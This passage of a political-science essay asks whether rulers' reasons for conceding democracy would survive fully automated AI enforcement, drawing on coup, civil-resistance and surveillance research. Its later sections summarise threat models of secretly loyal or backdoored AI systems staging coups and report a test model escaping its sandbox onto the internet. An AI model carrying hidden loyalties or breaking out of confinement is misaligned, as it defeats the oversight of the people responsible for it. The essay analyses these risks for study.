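# Why rulers concede democracy, and which of their reasons would survive fully automated enforcement

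## What it means for a ruler to concede democracy, and what automated enforcement would change

Democratization is the change from a government that its people cannot vote out to one that they can. It has happened when crowds or armies overthrew rulers, when victorious foreign powers insisted on elections, and when rulers allowed free elections while they still had the means to refuse. One of the clear cases of deliberate choice in *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020), a survey of democratizations since 1800, is King Frederick VII of Denmark, who accepted a constitutional monarchy in 1848.

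Choices like Frederick's are puzzling because the ruler gives up some power that looked safe to keep. Political scientists mostly explain such choices by things ordinary people can do for or to a ruler, such as working, paying taxes, fighting, rioting or refusing orders. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have therefore begun to ask whether these explanations would still hold if machines did the policing, soldiering and paperwork. The question concerns much of the world. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, cites figures from V-Dem, a project that measures democracy. By its count there are 92 autocracies, and 41 percent of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more authoritarian.

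### What counts as a concession

In this report, an incumbent is the person, party, junta or ruling group that holds power without free elections. A concession is an incumbent's decision to allow free elections, or to widen the vote, while it could still have tried to hold on to power.

That rules out sham elections, because a ruler who gives everyone a ballot with a single name on it has conceded nothing. In *Polyarchy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl placed governments on two scales: how openly opponents may compete for power (contestation), and how much of the population may take part (inclusiveness). A country can be high on one and near zero on the other. When Dahl wrote, the Soviet Union had universal suffrage and almost no contestation. Britain had plenty of contestation by the end of the eighteenth century but a tiny electorate until the reforms of 1867 and 1884. A parliament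 of property owners does concede something when it lets farm workers vote.

Overthrow also doesn't count as a concession. In Paris in 1848, a group that included journalists, socialist agitators and a romantic poet declared the republic after King Louis-Philippe had refused even mild reforms. Foreign imposition doesn't count either, as in Hungary in 1920, where France insisted on a democratic government, or in Japan under American occupation. Foreign pressure short of occupation is harder to classify. An incumbent whose patron threatens to withdraw support can still refuse and accept the loss, so giving in to such a threat counts here as a concession.

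A ruler can concede democracy without losing power. Slater and Wong (2012), two political scientists who study Asia's ruling parties, point out that a military government leaves office when it restores democracy, while a ruling party can hold free elections and win them. Taiwan's ruling party stayed in power after it conceded democracy. In *The Strength to Concede*, Slater and Wong (2013) write that such parties want to go on ruling, and that authoritarian rule is only one way of doing that.

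Concession seems to be the less common way democracy comes about. Treisman sorted 270 episodes by the path that led to democracy. Averaged over eight definitions of democratization, 23 percent were deliberate, 3 percent were unintended but unavoidable, and in the remaining 74 percent the incumbent had made at least one mistake that helped bring democracy about. The 23 percent only approximates the share of concessions, because it includes reforms under foreign occupation and leaves out rulers who blundered first and then chose reform on purpose. Treisman also checked five theories of deliberate choice against the record, and at least one of them fit in 29 percent of cases on average. The five theories don't cover every motive, and both sets of figures rest mostly on one scholar's judgments, though an assistant independently coded 14 of the episodes and largely agreed.

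### When conceding beats holding on

In Dahl's account, a government may lose to its opponents if it tolerates them, but suppressing them also harms the government, sometimes far more. He argued that political competition becomes more likely as suppression becomes more harmful to the government relative to toleration.

A few symbols turn this into a comparison that an incumbent could make, the concession condition. It is only an illustration: nobody has measured these quantities for a real ruler, and the numbers below are invented. Holding on is worth

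A = (1 − q)(R − k) + qL

and conceding is worth

D = wE + (1 − w)S.

The incumbent concedes when D is at least as large as A.

| Symbol | Meaning | People enforce | Machines enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | value of unchecked rule | 100 | 100 |
| k | cost of repression | 20 | 2 |
| q | chance that force removes the incumbent | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| L | payoff after an overthrow | −50 | −50 |
| w | chance of winning free elections | 0.6 | 0.6 |
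| E | value of governing by election | 70 | 70 |
| S | value of losing safely | 20 | 20 |

The cost of repression is whatever a ruler loses by putting down opposition, including money, output and the loyalty of supporters. When people do the enforcing, the ruler's expected payoff is 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 50 = 41 from holding on to power and 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50 from conceding, so this ruler concedes.

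If unchecked rule is worth 100, Dahl's cost of toleration is 50 and his cost of suppression is 59. The cost of suppression consists of 14 for the expected cost of repression and 45, about three times as much, for the risk of losing everything. If the chance of overthrow fell below about 23 percent, with everything else the same, the incumbent would refuse to concede. A junta with no party to run for it has a w close to zero, so conceding is worth only S, and the chance of overthrow would have to reach about 46 percent before it conceded.

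Broadly, then, either a low A or a high D can lead a ruler to concede. The scholar Michael Miller, quoted on the Democracy Paradox podcast page *Democratization Through Strength*, makes much the same point. He argues that democratization is most likely when it shifts power least, either because leaders are already weak or because they expect to be strong afterwards.

The motives in the literature pull on different symbols:

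- An incumbent that fears revolt sees a high q and a dreadful L.
- One that needs people to work, pay taxes or fight may trade the vote for their cooperation, because repression that drives them to withhold it makes k large.
- One that expects to win free elections has a high w.
- The wish for legitimacy, which is the acceptance of a ruler's right to rule, can raise E, since an elected government has a claim that an unelected one lacks.
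- An incumbent that expects to lose power sooner or later may want insurance, meaning rules that make S much better than L.
- Rival power holders who cannot beat one another may strike an elite pact, an agreement on how to compete and on each other's safety, which raises S and lowers the risk each runs from the others.

Citizens' leverage is what people can withhold from a ruler or inflict on one, and it enters mainly through q and k. Treisman also tested another motive, the wish to push future governments away from patronage and towards public services, and found it in only 1 to 2 percent of cases.

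Two of the symbols, q and w, stand for the incumbent's beliefs, which can be wrong. Suppose the incumbent puts its chance of winning at 0.6 but the true figure is 0.3. Conceding is then worth 35, less than the 41 from holding on. Treisman would call conceding in this case a mistake, since he judges a choice by the objective odds, not the ruler's estimate of them.

The comparison also treats the incumbent as a single decision-maker, which it rarely is. Kaire argues that dictators sometimes crack down on the opposition to reassure their own party officials and officers. Such repression lowers the chance of a coup, which offsets some of its drawbacks for the dictator. S is worth 20 only if the incumbent believes that the winners will leave it alone. A promise is hard to believe when the promiser will later be able to break it. This difficulty, known as the commitment problem, can prevent a concession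 that both sides would prefer.

### What changes when machines enforce

Rulers act through enforcers, meaning the soldiers, police, intelligence staff and officials who carry out their orders. Enforcers have to be paid, and they can refuse orders. Fully automated enforcement is the hypothetical case in which AI systems do all coercion and administration on the orders of whoever controls them. Today's systems do much less than that, though *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that AI has already sharply reduced the money and labour that mass surveillance requires. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the fully automated case, in which a dictator's drones and robots are totally loyal and put down any uprising.

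The last column of the table is a guess at what that would mean. Holding on is now worth 0.98 × 98 − 0.02 × 50, or about 95, while conceding is still worth 50. Even if the incumbent were certain to win every free election, conceding would be worth only 70. The cost of suppression has fallen from 59 to 5, and the cost of toleration has barely changed.

The two reductions don't matter equally. If machines only made repression cheap and left the chance of overthrow at 0.3, holding on would be worth about 54, and an incumbent with a 70 percent chance of winning an election would still concede. If machines only made overthrow unlikely and repression cost as much as before, holding on would be worth about 77, which is already more than certain victory. In this example safety decides the matter and cheapness merely tilts it. (Other numbers would give other margins, of course.)

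Whatever the numbers, D cannot exceed the larger of E and S, because it is an average of the two. Once holding on is worth more than both, the incumbent prefers it regardless of their chances at the polls. As k and q shrink towards zero, A approaches R, so a perfectly secure incumbent would concede only if governing by election or a safe retirement were worth at least as much as unchecked rule, which is hard to imagine for most rulers. When the risk of overthrow is low, a worse L would also do little to encourage concession. At a 2 percent chance of overthrow, L would have to fall to about −1,300 before an incumbent certain of electoral victory preferred elections.

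A motive therefore survives automation only if it raises E until elected office competes with unchecked rule, or if it rests on a danger that machines do not remove. With repression nearly free, even a 19 percent chance of removal would be enough to persuade an incumbent who was sure to win elections to concede. But the danger is a reason to concede only if conceding reduces it.

Disobedient machines are a good test of that last condition. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Threats of punishment work on people because they fear the consequences, but an AI agent has nothing comparable to fear and no loyalty to the regime. Automation would also leave the state with more redundant and disaffected citizens. If the argument is right, q does not fall to 0.02. The ruler still might not call an election, since machines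 that ignore a dictator might also ignore a parliament. But unrest among redundant citizens could give the ruler a reason to hold elections, which might calm it, provided the machines were unreliable enough for the unrest to be dangerous.

### Versions of the hypothesis

How much leverage citizens keep under automated enforcement depends first on what other work is automated. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) treats the state's need for tax revenue and its need for human security forces as separate reasons rulers depend on citizens, and AI could remove one before the other. If AI automates enforcement while the economy still runs on human labour, people can no longer win by revolt, but they can still stop working. That gives them real leverage, though less than it might seem. With the chance of overthrow at 2 percent, an incumbent certain of winning elections would concede democracy only if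 repression meant losing about 28, more than a quarter of the value of unchecked rule. For an incumbent with a 60 percent chance of winning, the loss would have to be about 48. A general strike might cause losses that large for a while, but a shortfall in tax revenue probably wouldn't.

If AI systems also do most of the work, this leverage disappears too. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares the result to a rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and so depends less on its citizens. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of how automation affects the causes of democracy, ranks the automation of labour as a greater threat than the automation of armies.

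It also matters who controls the machines. One person might command them all, or control might be split among the army, the police and the firms that build the systems. If it is split, an incumbent could be safe from its citizens but still in danger from its colleagues. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that automated forces could make coups more likely, because an insider could plant hidden instructions or a back door, or an attacker could hack the systems and seize them. A rival with a one-in-three chance of success would restore most of the old danger, enough that even the incumbent with a 60 percent chance at the polls would concede. It is less clear that the incumbent would concede to the public, since it might prefer a private deal with the rival that left everyone else without a vote.

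### Triggers and permissive conditions

A trigger gives a ruler a reason to act, while a permissive condition only makes acting easy or safe. Explanations of democratization often fail to distinguish the two, and automation may affect them very differently.

Slater and Wong's account of strong ruling parties contains both. Such a party has a record of economic growth, a capable state behind it and weak opponents, so it can expect to win a free election. This makes conceding safe but not attractive, and in their account a party at the height of its power is unlikely to do it. The party must also receive a clear signal that its power has passed its peak: a bad result in a controlled election, an economic crisis, protests against its right to rule, or a foreign sponsor's threat to withdraw. Its leaders must then decide that reform is the better way to keep power, and Slater and Wong stress that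 they may decide otherwise.

Automated enforcement could leave the permissive condition in place but remove the trigger. The incumbent with machine enforcers and certain victory at the polls could concede safely, since it would win and go on governing, but it would give up 25 points of value for nothing in return. A protest or a poor election result that was once a sign of possible overthrow would now be a sign only that the incumbent had become less popular, which it could ignore unless popularity mattered to it for some other reason.

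## Soldiers, police and officials who can refuse

In the worked example, the risk of overthrow accounted for most of the expected loss from suppression, and that risk depends largely on people the incumbent employs. Crowds rarely defeat an army. They win when enough of the people ordered to stop them disobey. Officers can also remove a ruler without a crowd.

### From an order to its execution

An order to break up a demonstration passes through many hands, and at each stage people can fail the ruler in their own way.

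| Stage | Who has to act | How they can fail the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the threat | Informers, analysts, local officials | Play it down, inflate it, warn the targets |
| Passing the order down | Ministers, district officials, clerks | Delay, ask for it in writing, leak it |
| Turning it into a plan | Local commanders | Read it narrowly, report that units are not ready |
| Assembling the force | Soldiers, police, militia | Call in sick, stay at home |
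| Using force | The men facing the crowd | Aim high, stand aside, change sides |
| Punishing people afterwards | Prosecutors, judges, jailers | Lose the file, acquit, release |

Open refusal is dangerous. Most of these failures are quieter, and a ruler can't easily tell them from ordinary incompetence.

Whether a soldier obeys depends a good deal on what he expects other soldiers to do. Suppose he faces a punishment of F for refusing if the regime survives, and a punishment of T for firing if the regime falls and he stands trial. Shooting at people also carries a burden of m, from his conscience or his family's disapproval, whatever happens later. If he thinks the regime will survive with probability p, he obeys when pF is greater than (1 − p)T + m, or when p is above (T + m)/(F + T). If F and T are 10 and m is 2 (invented numbers again), he fires only if he gives the regime a better than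 60 percent chance of surviving. If the crowd includes his neighbours and m rises to 6, the threshold is 80 percent. But the regime's survival depends on how many soldiers fire, so each soldier has to guess what the others expect, and an army that seemed loyal can stop obeying within a day.

The ruler has to make the same guess. If the ruler gives the order and the troops refuse, everyone learns that the regime can't defend itself, so a ruler with doubts may prefer not to give it. The possibility of refusal can therefore push an incumbent towards a concession even when no soldier has disobeyed, because the concession condition depends on the incumbent's estimate of q.

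### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

East Germany's government had about 8,000 police, soldiers, militiamen and security agents in Leipzig that evening and didn't use them. Since early September, people leaving the Monday prayers for peace at the Church of St Nicholas had been marching through the city centre, perhaps 20,000 on 2 October. On 8 October Erich Honecker, who led the ruling Socialist Unity Party, told its district chiefs to expect more riots and to prevent them from the outset. The local newspaper had already printed a letter in which a commander of the workers' militia, a part-time force the party recruited in factories, offered to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. Hospitals reportedly set aside beds and blood.

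In *The Collapse* (2014), the historian Mary Elise Sarotte reconstructs what followed. Some enforcers were already reluctant, and by several accounts some militiamen never reported for duty. A theologian, a cabaret performer, the conductor Kurt Masur and three of the party's district secretaries issued an appeal for calm and dialogue, which loudspeakers broadcast across the centre. About 70,000 people came, nearly nine for every member of the force. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting district party chief, telephoned Egon Krenz, who was responsible for security in the party leadership, and asked for a decision. Krenz promised to call back. With the crowd already moving, Hackenberg told the units to pull back and defend only themselves. By the time Krenz called back to approve, most of the marchers had passed.

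There was no mass mutiny in Leipzig, and historians have found no general order to shoot that the troops could have refused. Enforcement failed higher up, among officials who each wanted someone else to take responsibility. It is hard to separate the influence of any doubts Hackenberg had about his men from that of the crowd's size, his horror of a massacre and his knowledge that Soviet troops would stay in barracks.

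A week later the march was much larger, and on 18 October the party replaced Honecker with Krenz. In December it agreed at a round table with the opposition to hold free elections, and in March 1990 its successor won about 16 percent of the vote. The party had lost so much control by December that its promise of elections could be called either a concession or a surrender. But the decision on 9 October was a real choice, and it made the later decisions much harder to avoid.

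Refusal doesn't always spread. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the demonstrators. His superiors replaced him, the 38th entered the city without him, and a court martial sent him to prison. Deng Xiaoping's government had other commanders, and it brought in units from far away whose soldiers had no neighbours among the demonstrators.

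*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Nonviolent campaigns that produced defections from the security forces were 46 times as likely to succeed as those that did not. The largest nonviolent campaigns had about a 60 percent chance of producing such defections.

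The figure of 46 comes from a regression and is best read as a ratio of odds. If a campaign without defections had a one in ten chance of success, multiplying its odds by 46 would raise that chance to about five in six. The figure must partly reflect reverse causation, since soldiers desert a regime that they already expect to lose. It may also understate the effect of defections, because when a ruler doesn't order a crackdown for fear that troops would refuse, there is no defection to count. Many of the successful campaigns also overthrew the ruler rather than winning concessions. Still, the record gives incumbents good reason to worry about the loyalty of their security forces.

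### Guards who can take over, and guards who can't do the job

A force that reliably obeys poses a different danger to a ruler, because it can obey somebody else. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32.

Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni modeled this problem formally in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (2010). A rich elite wants to keep the majority from voting and needs soldiers to do it. It can create a strong army and pay it so well that the officers have no reason to rebel, create one but pay it less and risk a coup, or forgo repression and let democracy come. Because the officers could seize power, keeping them loyal requires higher pay, which makes repression expensive even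 in years with no unrest or coup. If it is expensive enough, the elite does better to concede democracy. In the concession condition, soldiers' pay and privileges raise k, and the chance that they will want more raises q.

Svolik argues in *Contracting on Violence* (2013) that open military intervention is most likely when rulers face a moderate popular threat. Rulers who face little threat can keep their armies small, while those who face a grave one have to give the generals nearly everything they ask for. Between these extremes, the generals matter enough to make demands, but the ruler still resists them.

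The proportions matter for automation. In the worked example the chance of overthrow was 30 percent. Split it in the proportion of Svolik's two counts, with about 26 points for coups and 4 for revolts that the troops decline to stop. The incumbent in that example refused to concede once the chance fell below about 23 percent. A machine that only guaranteed that somebody would stop a crowd would leave the total at 26, and the incumbent would still concede. One that only made the officers safe would take it down to 4, and the incumbent would hold on. (The balance would shift for a ruler who faced more danger from the street.)

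Rulers have long protected themselves from able subordinates by appointing less able ones. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why this can be rational. A vizier (any close subordinate) hears of a plot and must decide whether to join it. A competent vizier can tell a strong plotter from a weak one, so he betrays the ruler exactly when betrayal is likely to succeed. A mediocre vizier can't tell, and since dictators kill failed traitors, he is safer staying loyal. Weak and threatened dictators therefore give up the most competence, although they need it most.

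As a result, the security service misreads crowds, shoots when it should wait and tells the ruler what he wants to hear. This makes repression more damaging to the ruler and more likely to fail.

### Watching enforcers and replacing them

Gunitsky and Schneier (2026) argue in *The AI Autocrat*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that artificial intelligence offers a dictator two ways to depend less on the loyalty of subordinates. It can monitor them more closely, which makes shirking and plotting riskier, or it can do their jobs. A ruler with good enough monitoring could risk appointing a competent vizier, and wouldn't need one at all if AI could do the vizier's job.

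Monitoring officials is further along than replacing them. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) points out that politicians have never been able to observe fully what their officials think or do, which lets officials resist abuses. States now collect more data on their own staff, and AI tools can merge records once held in separate systems. Nagawa concludes that illiberal leaders can already identify and punish officials they consider disloyal in large numbers. If so, officials will lose the ability to resist by leaking information or losing files well before policing is automated.

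China's experience with a system called Zero Trust suggests that automated monitoring of officials is easier to build than to keep running. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies developed it to catch corrupt officials, and it ran in about 30 counties and cities, Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* in February 2019. It cross-checked more than 150 government databases for signs such as an unexplained jump in an official's savings, and flagged about 8,700 people for suspected embezzlement, nepotism and similar offences. Most of them kept their jobs. By then, several local governments had switched the system off under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

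Zero Trust needed data and budgets that local officials controlled, and its findings had no effect unless other officials pursued them. A ruler who wants to monitor all officials has to depend on those same officials to do it. Corruption is a special case, though, because so many officials could be accused of it that they shared an interest in denying the system data. A search for disloyalty alone might have met less resistance.

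Machines have replaced people most in jobs that consist of words and images. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign against the war in Ukraine. A generated presenter wouldn't stage such a protest. Two and a half years later Margarita Simonyan, who runs the state network RT, said that a growing number of its presenters were not real people. In autumn 2026 RT put a generated Dostoevsky on air to denounce Russians who had left the country. Nobody outside RT knows whether a journalist or a language model wrote his lines, according to *Une chaîne russe fait parler Dostoïevski à l’écran grâce à l’IA*, an article on the French technology site Clubic. RT has replaced some of its presenters, but it is less clear whether it has replaced the staff behind them.

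The automation of government offices is still mostly at the planning stage. Russia's minister for digital development said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials or slightly more. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that autonomous AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. Democracies are adopting AI too. The US government listed 3,611 active or planned uses across its agencies in April 2026, as Sanders and Schneier reported in *The Guardian*. None of these figures measures how much of officials' power to refuse orders has disappeared. Half of a government's operations could be routine tasks such as renewing permits, and automating those wouldn't help a ruler whose police refuse to act.

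Full automation would go much further. If machines had replaced the soldiers, police and officials in Leipzig in 1989, they would not have faced trial or had neighbours in the crowd. T and m would both have been zero in the soldier's calculation, so the machines would have obeyed however poor the regime's prospects looked, and doubt could not have spread from one unit to the next. There would have been no militiamen to stay at home and no district secretaries to sign an appeal with a conductor. Krenz could still have hesitated, but his hesitation would not necessarily have prevented an attack. It did in 1989 because men with guns were waiting for someone to take responsibility. With automated units, the leadership could have made Honecker's message of 8 October a standing instruction, to be carried out unless somebody acted to stop it.

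### Seeing is not enforcing

Fully automated enforcement does not exist yet. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) objects that although AI gives autocrats an unprecedented ability to monitor people, someone still has to act on what they see, and a regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. Better surveillance covers the first row of the table but leaves most of the other rows unchanged.

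Alexander Bastrykin, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, has announced that biometric software lets his investigators search terabytes of video and identify hundreds of suspects, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) reports that police used surveillance footage to identify a pensioner in Astrakhan who had written "No to War" on buildings in red marker. He received three years of restricted freedom. A 15-year-old girl in the south got 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing the name of the dead opposition leader Alexei Navalny on a bus stop. Software made the pensioner easier to find, but police officers, a prosecutor and a judge still had to decide that his slogan was worth their time.

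After the protests of 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women went on breaking it. In January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Despite its cameras, the government still needed armed men to put down the protests. Some of them were foreigners, who may have been less likely to refuse orders because they were less likely to recognise anyone in the crowd.

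Iran therefore supports Lian's description of where power lies, but it also shows why that description offers only limited hope. Depending on armed men restrains a ruler only if those men might refuse orders, and in January 2026 enough of them obeyed.

The last-mile objection applies to surveillance without automated force, but not to fully automated enforcement, where by definition machines also use the force. Going from the first to the second is a large step, because it requires machines that can move through a city, enter a building and detain a person without killing everyone inside. That is a harder problem than matching faces.

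### Errors at any threshold

Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that predicting who is dangerous creates what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Any system that makes such predictions needs a threshold for acting on them. A low threshold leads the police to harass innocent people, who become angry, while a high one lets real opponents through.

Their example is a population of a million with ten real threats and a system that is 99 percent accurate. The system will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag 1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine. If the regime raises the threshold until the system flags one innocent person in 10,000, and this lowers the catch rate to 60 percent (both figures are invented), there will be only about 100 false alarms, but it will miss four of the ten threats. Human analysts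 can check the alarms, but then files pile up and the regime loses the speed that made the system attractive.

The number of false alarms depends on the system's error rate as well as on how rare the threats are. A system that wrongly flagged one person in a million would produce about one false alarm in a population of a million, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic.

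Their other two reasons are stronger. Once people know what the system looks for, they change their behaviour, such as by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. And officials feed it figures that make themselves look good. They also use it for their own purposes. In 2022, officials in Henan province who were facing a bank scandal reportedly turned depositors' pandemic health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest.

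Most of the 70,000 people who marched in Leipzig on 9 October decided to go when they saw others going. They had not been hidden dissidents a month earlier, so even a perfect reading of their intentions in early September would have found very little.

A smaller share of alarms are false when a ruler monitors his own staff. Suppose 200 of 10,000 officers are disloyal. A system with the same 99 percent accuracy would catch 198 of them and wrongly flag 98 loyal ones, so about two in three alarms would be correct. A tool that gives the police too many false leads about the public could therefore still be useful against plots, which have removed more dictators than any other danger.

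Full automation would not eliminate errors, but they would do the ruler less harm. Machines could investigate 10,000 alarms without a backlog. The anger of people wrongly punished would matter less if they had no means of hurting the ruler, so the threshold could stay low, leaving innocent people worse off than they are now. Wrongful punishment would still do the ruler some harm as long as the economy needed those people at work. The calibration dilemma is therefore a reason to concede mostly under partial automation.

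### The engineers and the suppliers

People also have to build, maintain and retrain the systems. Gunitsky and Schneier argue that a dictator who automates to escape unreliable people ends up depending on a smaller group whose work he can't judge. They call these engineers digital praetorians, after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes replaced them. The engineers choose which information reaches the ruler and which threats the system flags, so they could make a deal with a challenger and delay the alerts by a few hours.

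Rulers appear to recognize how much they need such people. When IT specialists began leaving Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and cheap mortgages, and gave their firms tax exemptions. That September, it also exempted IT workers from mobilization. A surveillance system may need only a few engineers, but a government can't know in advance which ones it will need, so it has to keep the whole profession content.

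This dependence on engineers does not necessarily bring a ruler closer to free elections. Conscripts in 1989 had parents and workmates in the marches, and their reluctance to use force gave citizens leverage. A few dozen well-paid engineers are easier to buy off, and if they do turn on the ruler, they have more to gain from installing a new patron than from a parliament. The ruler could still be overthrown, but the public would have little influence over whether that happened. Engineers who sympathise with the opposition and can damage the system without the ruler noticing would be an exception, because they might worry the ruler enough to negotiate.

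Most governments can't build the best AI systems and must rent them. OpenAI and Oracle will operate a large data centre in Abu Dhabi that is central to the Emirates' plans, so part of a Gulf monarchy's administration would run on machines controlled by American companies. Suppliers can withdraw their services, or their governments can force them to. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newly released Fable model, and the company shut it off for everyone because it couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, as Schneier recounted in *The Guardian*. The government lifted the restriction at the end of the month.

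Even the Pentagon has worried about depending on a supplier that can refuse. Anthropic wanted the Defense Department to promise not to use the company's technology for autonomous killing or domestic mass surveillance, and the department responded by labelling Anthropic a threat to its supply chain. In an interview quoted in Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), an undersecretary complained that "we are dependent on this one provider."

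Foreign suppliers could extract democratic concessions in a way that engineers cannot. A democratic government that could switch off a client's automated police could demand elections in return for leaving them on, much as foreign sponsors have prompted concessions by threatening to withdraw. This would work only if the supplier state cared more about the client's elections than about the contract, and if the client had no other supplier. Clients increasingly have alternatives. Chinese developers release many of their models openly for anyone to take and modify, as Global Voices notes. Nobody can recall a model that a ruler has already copied, although he will still need chips, and a handful of firms dominate the production of advanced ones.

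### Replacing the last staff

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives reasons to think these remaining dependencies could also disappear. Forethought is a research group that studies the consequences of very advanced AI. Its report considers systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber attack, and that can run robots as capable as human soldiers. Such systems could also do the engineers' work. A leader who came to power with human supporters could later replace all of them, including his closest allies.

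The paper explicitly says that this requires capabilities far beyond those of 2025. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but robots would need significant technical progress before they could match people at all tasks. The argument is therefore conditional, but it directly addresses Gunitsky and Schneier's case, which rests on the need for human maintenance. If AI systems can maintain and retrain one another, the digital praetorians will last only through the transition. Dependence on suppliers is more durable, because it ends only when the ruler owns the chips and the models outright. Until then, it is an open question whether the ruler or the supplier controls the enforcement.

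Automated systems can also break the limits set for them. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company had confined to an isolated environment for a hacking test, broke out onto the open internet and into another company's systems, as Raghavan and Schneier recounted in *Lawfare*. Removing the remaining human staff would not fix such a fault and might hide it. The fault also would not protect a crowd the way a conscript's reluctance does. The conscript holds back because of who is in front of him, while a system that exceeds its orders may just as easily use more force than the ruler wanted.

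A machine can also be perfectly obedient to the wrong person. Forethought describes how the head of an AI company could replace his employees with loyal AI systems, then tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, until systems with his hidden instructions were running an army. Researchers have already made demonstration models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. Tests before deployment might miss such a loyalty, especially if the company was technically far ahead of the testers.

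A dictator would struggle to test the system for hidden loyalties. He would need the experts he bought it to avoid, and an AI auditor from the same supplier might share the flaw. Forethought recommends that democracies buy military AI from several providers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A dictator afraid of a hidden loyalty might also buy from several suppliers to protect himself. His enforcement would then depend on systems from different makers, and he would again be unsure which of them would obey. Developers could also build systems that refuse unlawful orders, if the buyer would accept them.

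## Work, taxes and military service as reasons to grant the vote

Soldiers and officials can hurt a ruler by refusing orders. Other citizens can withhold military service, taxes and work, and a ruler may grant them political rights in exchange for these.

The more obvious ways for a ruler to get work, taxes or military service are to force people or offer them money, and money is usually a smaller concession than a parliament. Force works badly where effort is hard to see, since a conscript can avoid fighting and a clerk can work slowly. It is harder to explain why people would hold out for the vote when they could take the money.

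### Why a soldier might want a vote more than a pension

Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, use the commitment problem to explain why military service can lead an elite to grant the vote. A rich elite needs conscripts to fight hard, but its officers can't always tell who is shirking, so it promises the soldiers a share of its income. Once peace looks secure, the elite has an incentive to stop paying. The soldiers can foresee this, so the promise doesn't motivate them. If they get the vote, they and the rest of the poor majority can tax the rich themselves, in peace as well as in war.

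Elites rarely change a constitution during a war, so the vote, like a pension, can usually only be promised to soldiers. The promise of the vote is easier to believe because the elite has to keep it only once, soon after the war, when another war still seems likely and cheating the soldiers would be dangerous. The elite would have to keep paying a pension in later years, when war seems less likely.

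A simplified example with invented numbers shows when this matters. Suppose that pensions would cost the elite 80 over the years, and that democracy would cost it 90 because voters would take more. If the elite cheats on the pensions, the soldiers won't fight hard again and the country will lose its next war. Suppose the chance of such a defeat is 24 percent just after a war and 17 percent in a long peace, after discounting for how far off it is.

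| Cost of a defeat | Expected loss from cheating just after a war | Expected loss from cheating in a long peace | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48 | 34 | Offers nothing |
| 400 | 96 | 68 | Grants the vote |
| 600 | 144 | 102 | Pays the pensions |

If a defeat would cost the elite 400, it would stop paying soldiers' pensions during a long peace, because this would save 80 and add an expected loss of only 68. Soldiers don't trust a promise of pensions in this case, so only the vote will motivate them. Just after a war, the elite would rather grant the vote than risk defeat. If a defeat would cost 600, the elite would keep paying pensions through a long peace, so soldiers trust the promise and the elite never has to offer the vote. Democracy is therefore most likely when the foreign threat is moderate.

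Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Germany, exposed on several sides, built the world's most generous social insurance in the 1880s but kept real power away from voters. Britain, protected by the sea, enlarged its electorate from 8 million to 21 million near the end of the First World War. These cases support the explanation less than they seem to, because Ticchi and Vindigni didn't measure the threat to each country separately from the outcome. France was about as exposed as Germany, but all its men could vote. At Easter 1917 the Kaiser promised equal suffrage after the war. This fits the general idea of an exchange, but not the claim that a grave threat makes the vote unnecessary.

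Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, statistically tested the exchange of military service for the vote. They studied countries where some men still lacked the vote, from 1817 onwards, and found 47 extensions to poorer men in 1,371 country-years, about 3 in every 100. Conscription made an extension more likely, but only in wartime. It had no detectable effect on women's suffrage or other democratic reforms.

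That pattern helps to distinguish an exchange of votes for military service from a concession made out of fear of armed veterans. Veterans who frightened a government could have demanded any reform, and would have been most frightening just after the fighting stopped. A state can give the vote specifically to the men it drafts. The evidence is thin, because there are only 47 events to split between war and peace. Ingesson and colleagues also lagged their explanatory variables by a year, so a vote granted in the first year of peace can count as a wartime one.

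### Sweden between 1901 and 1921

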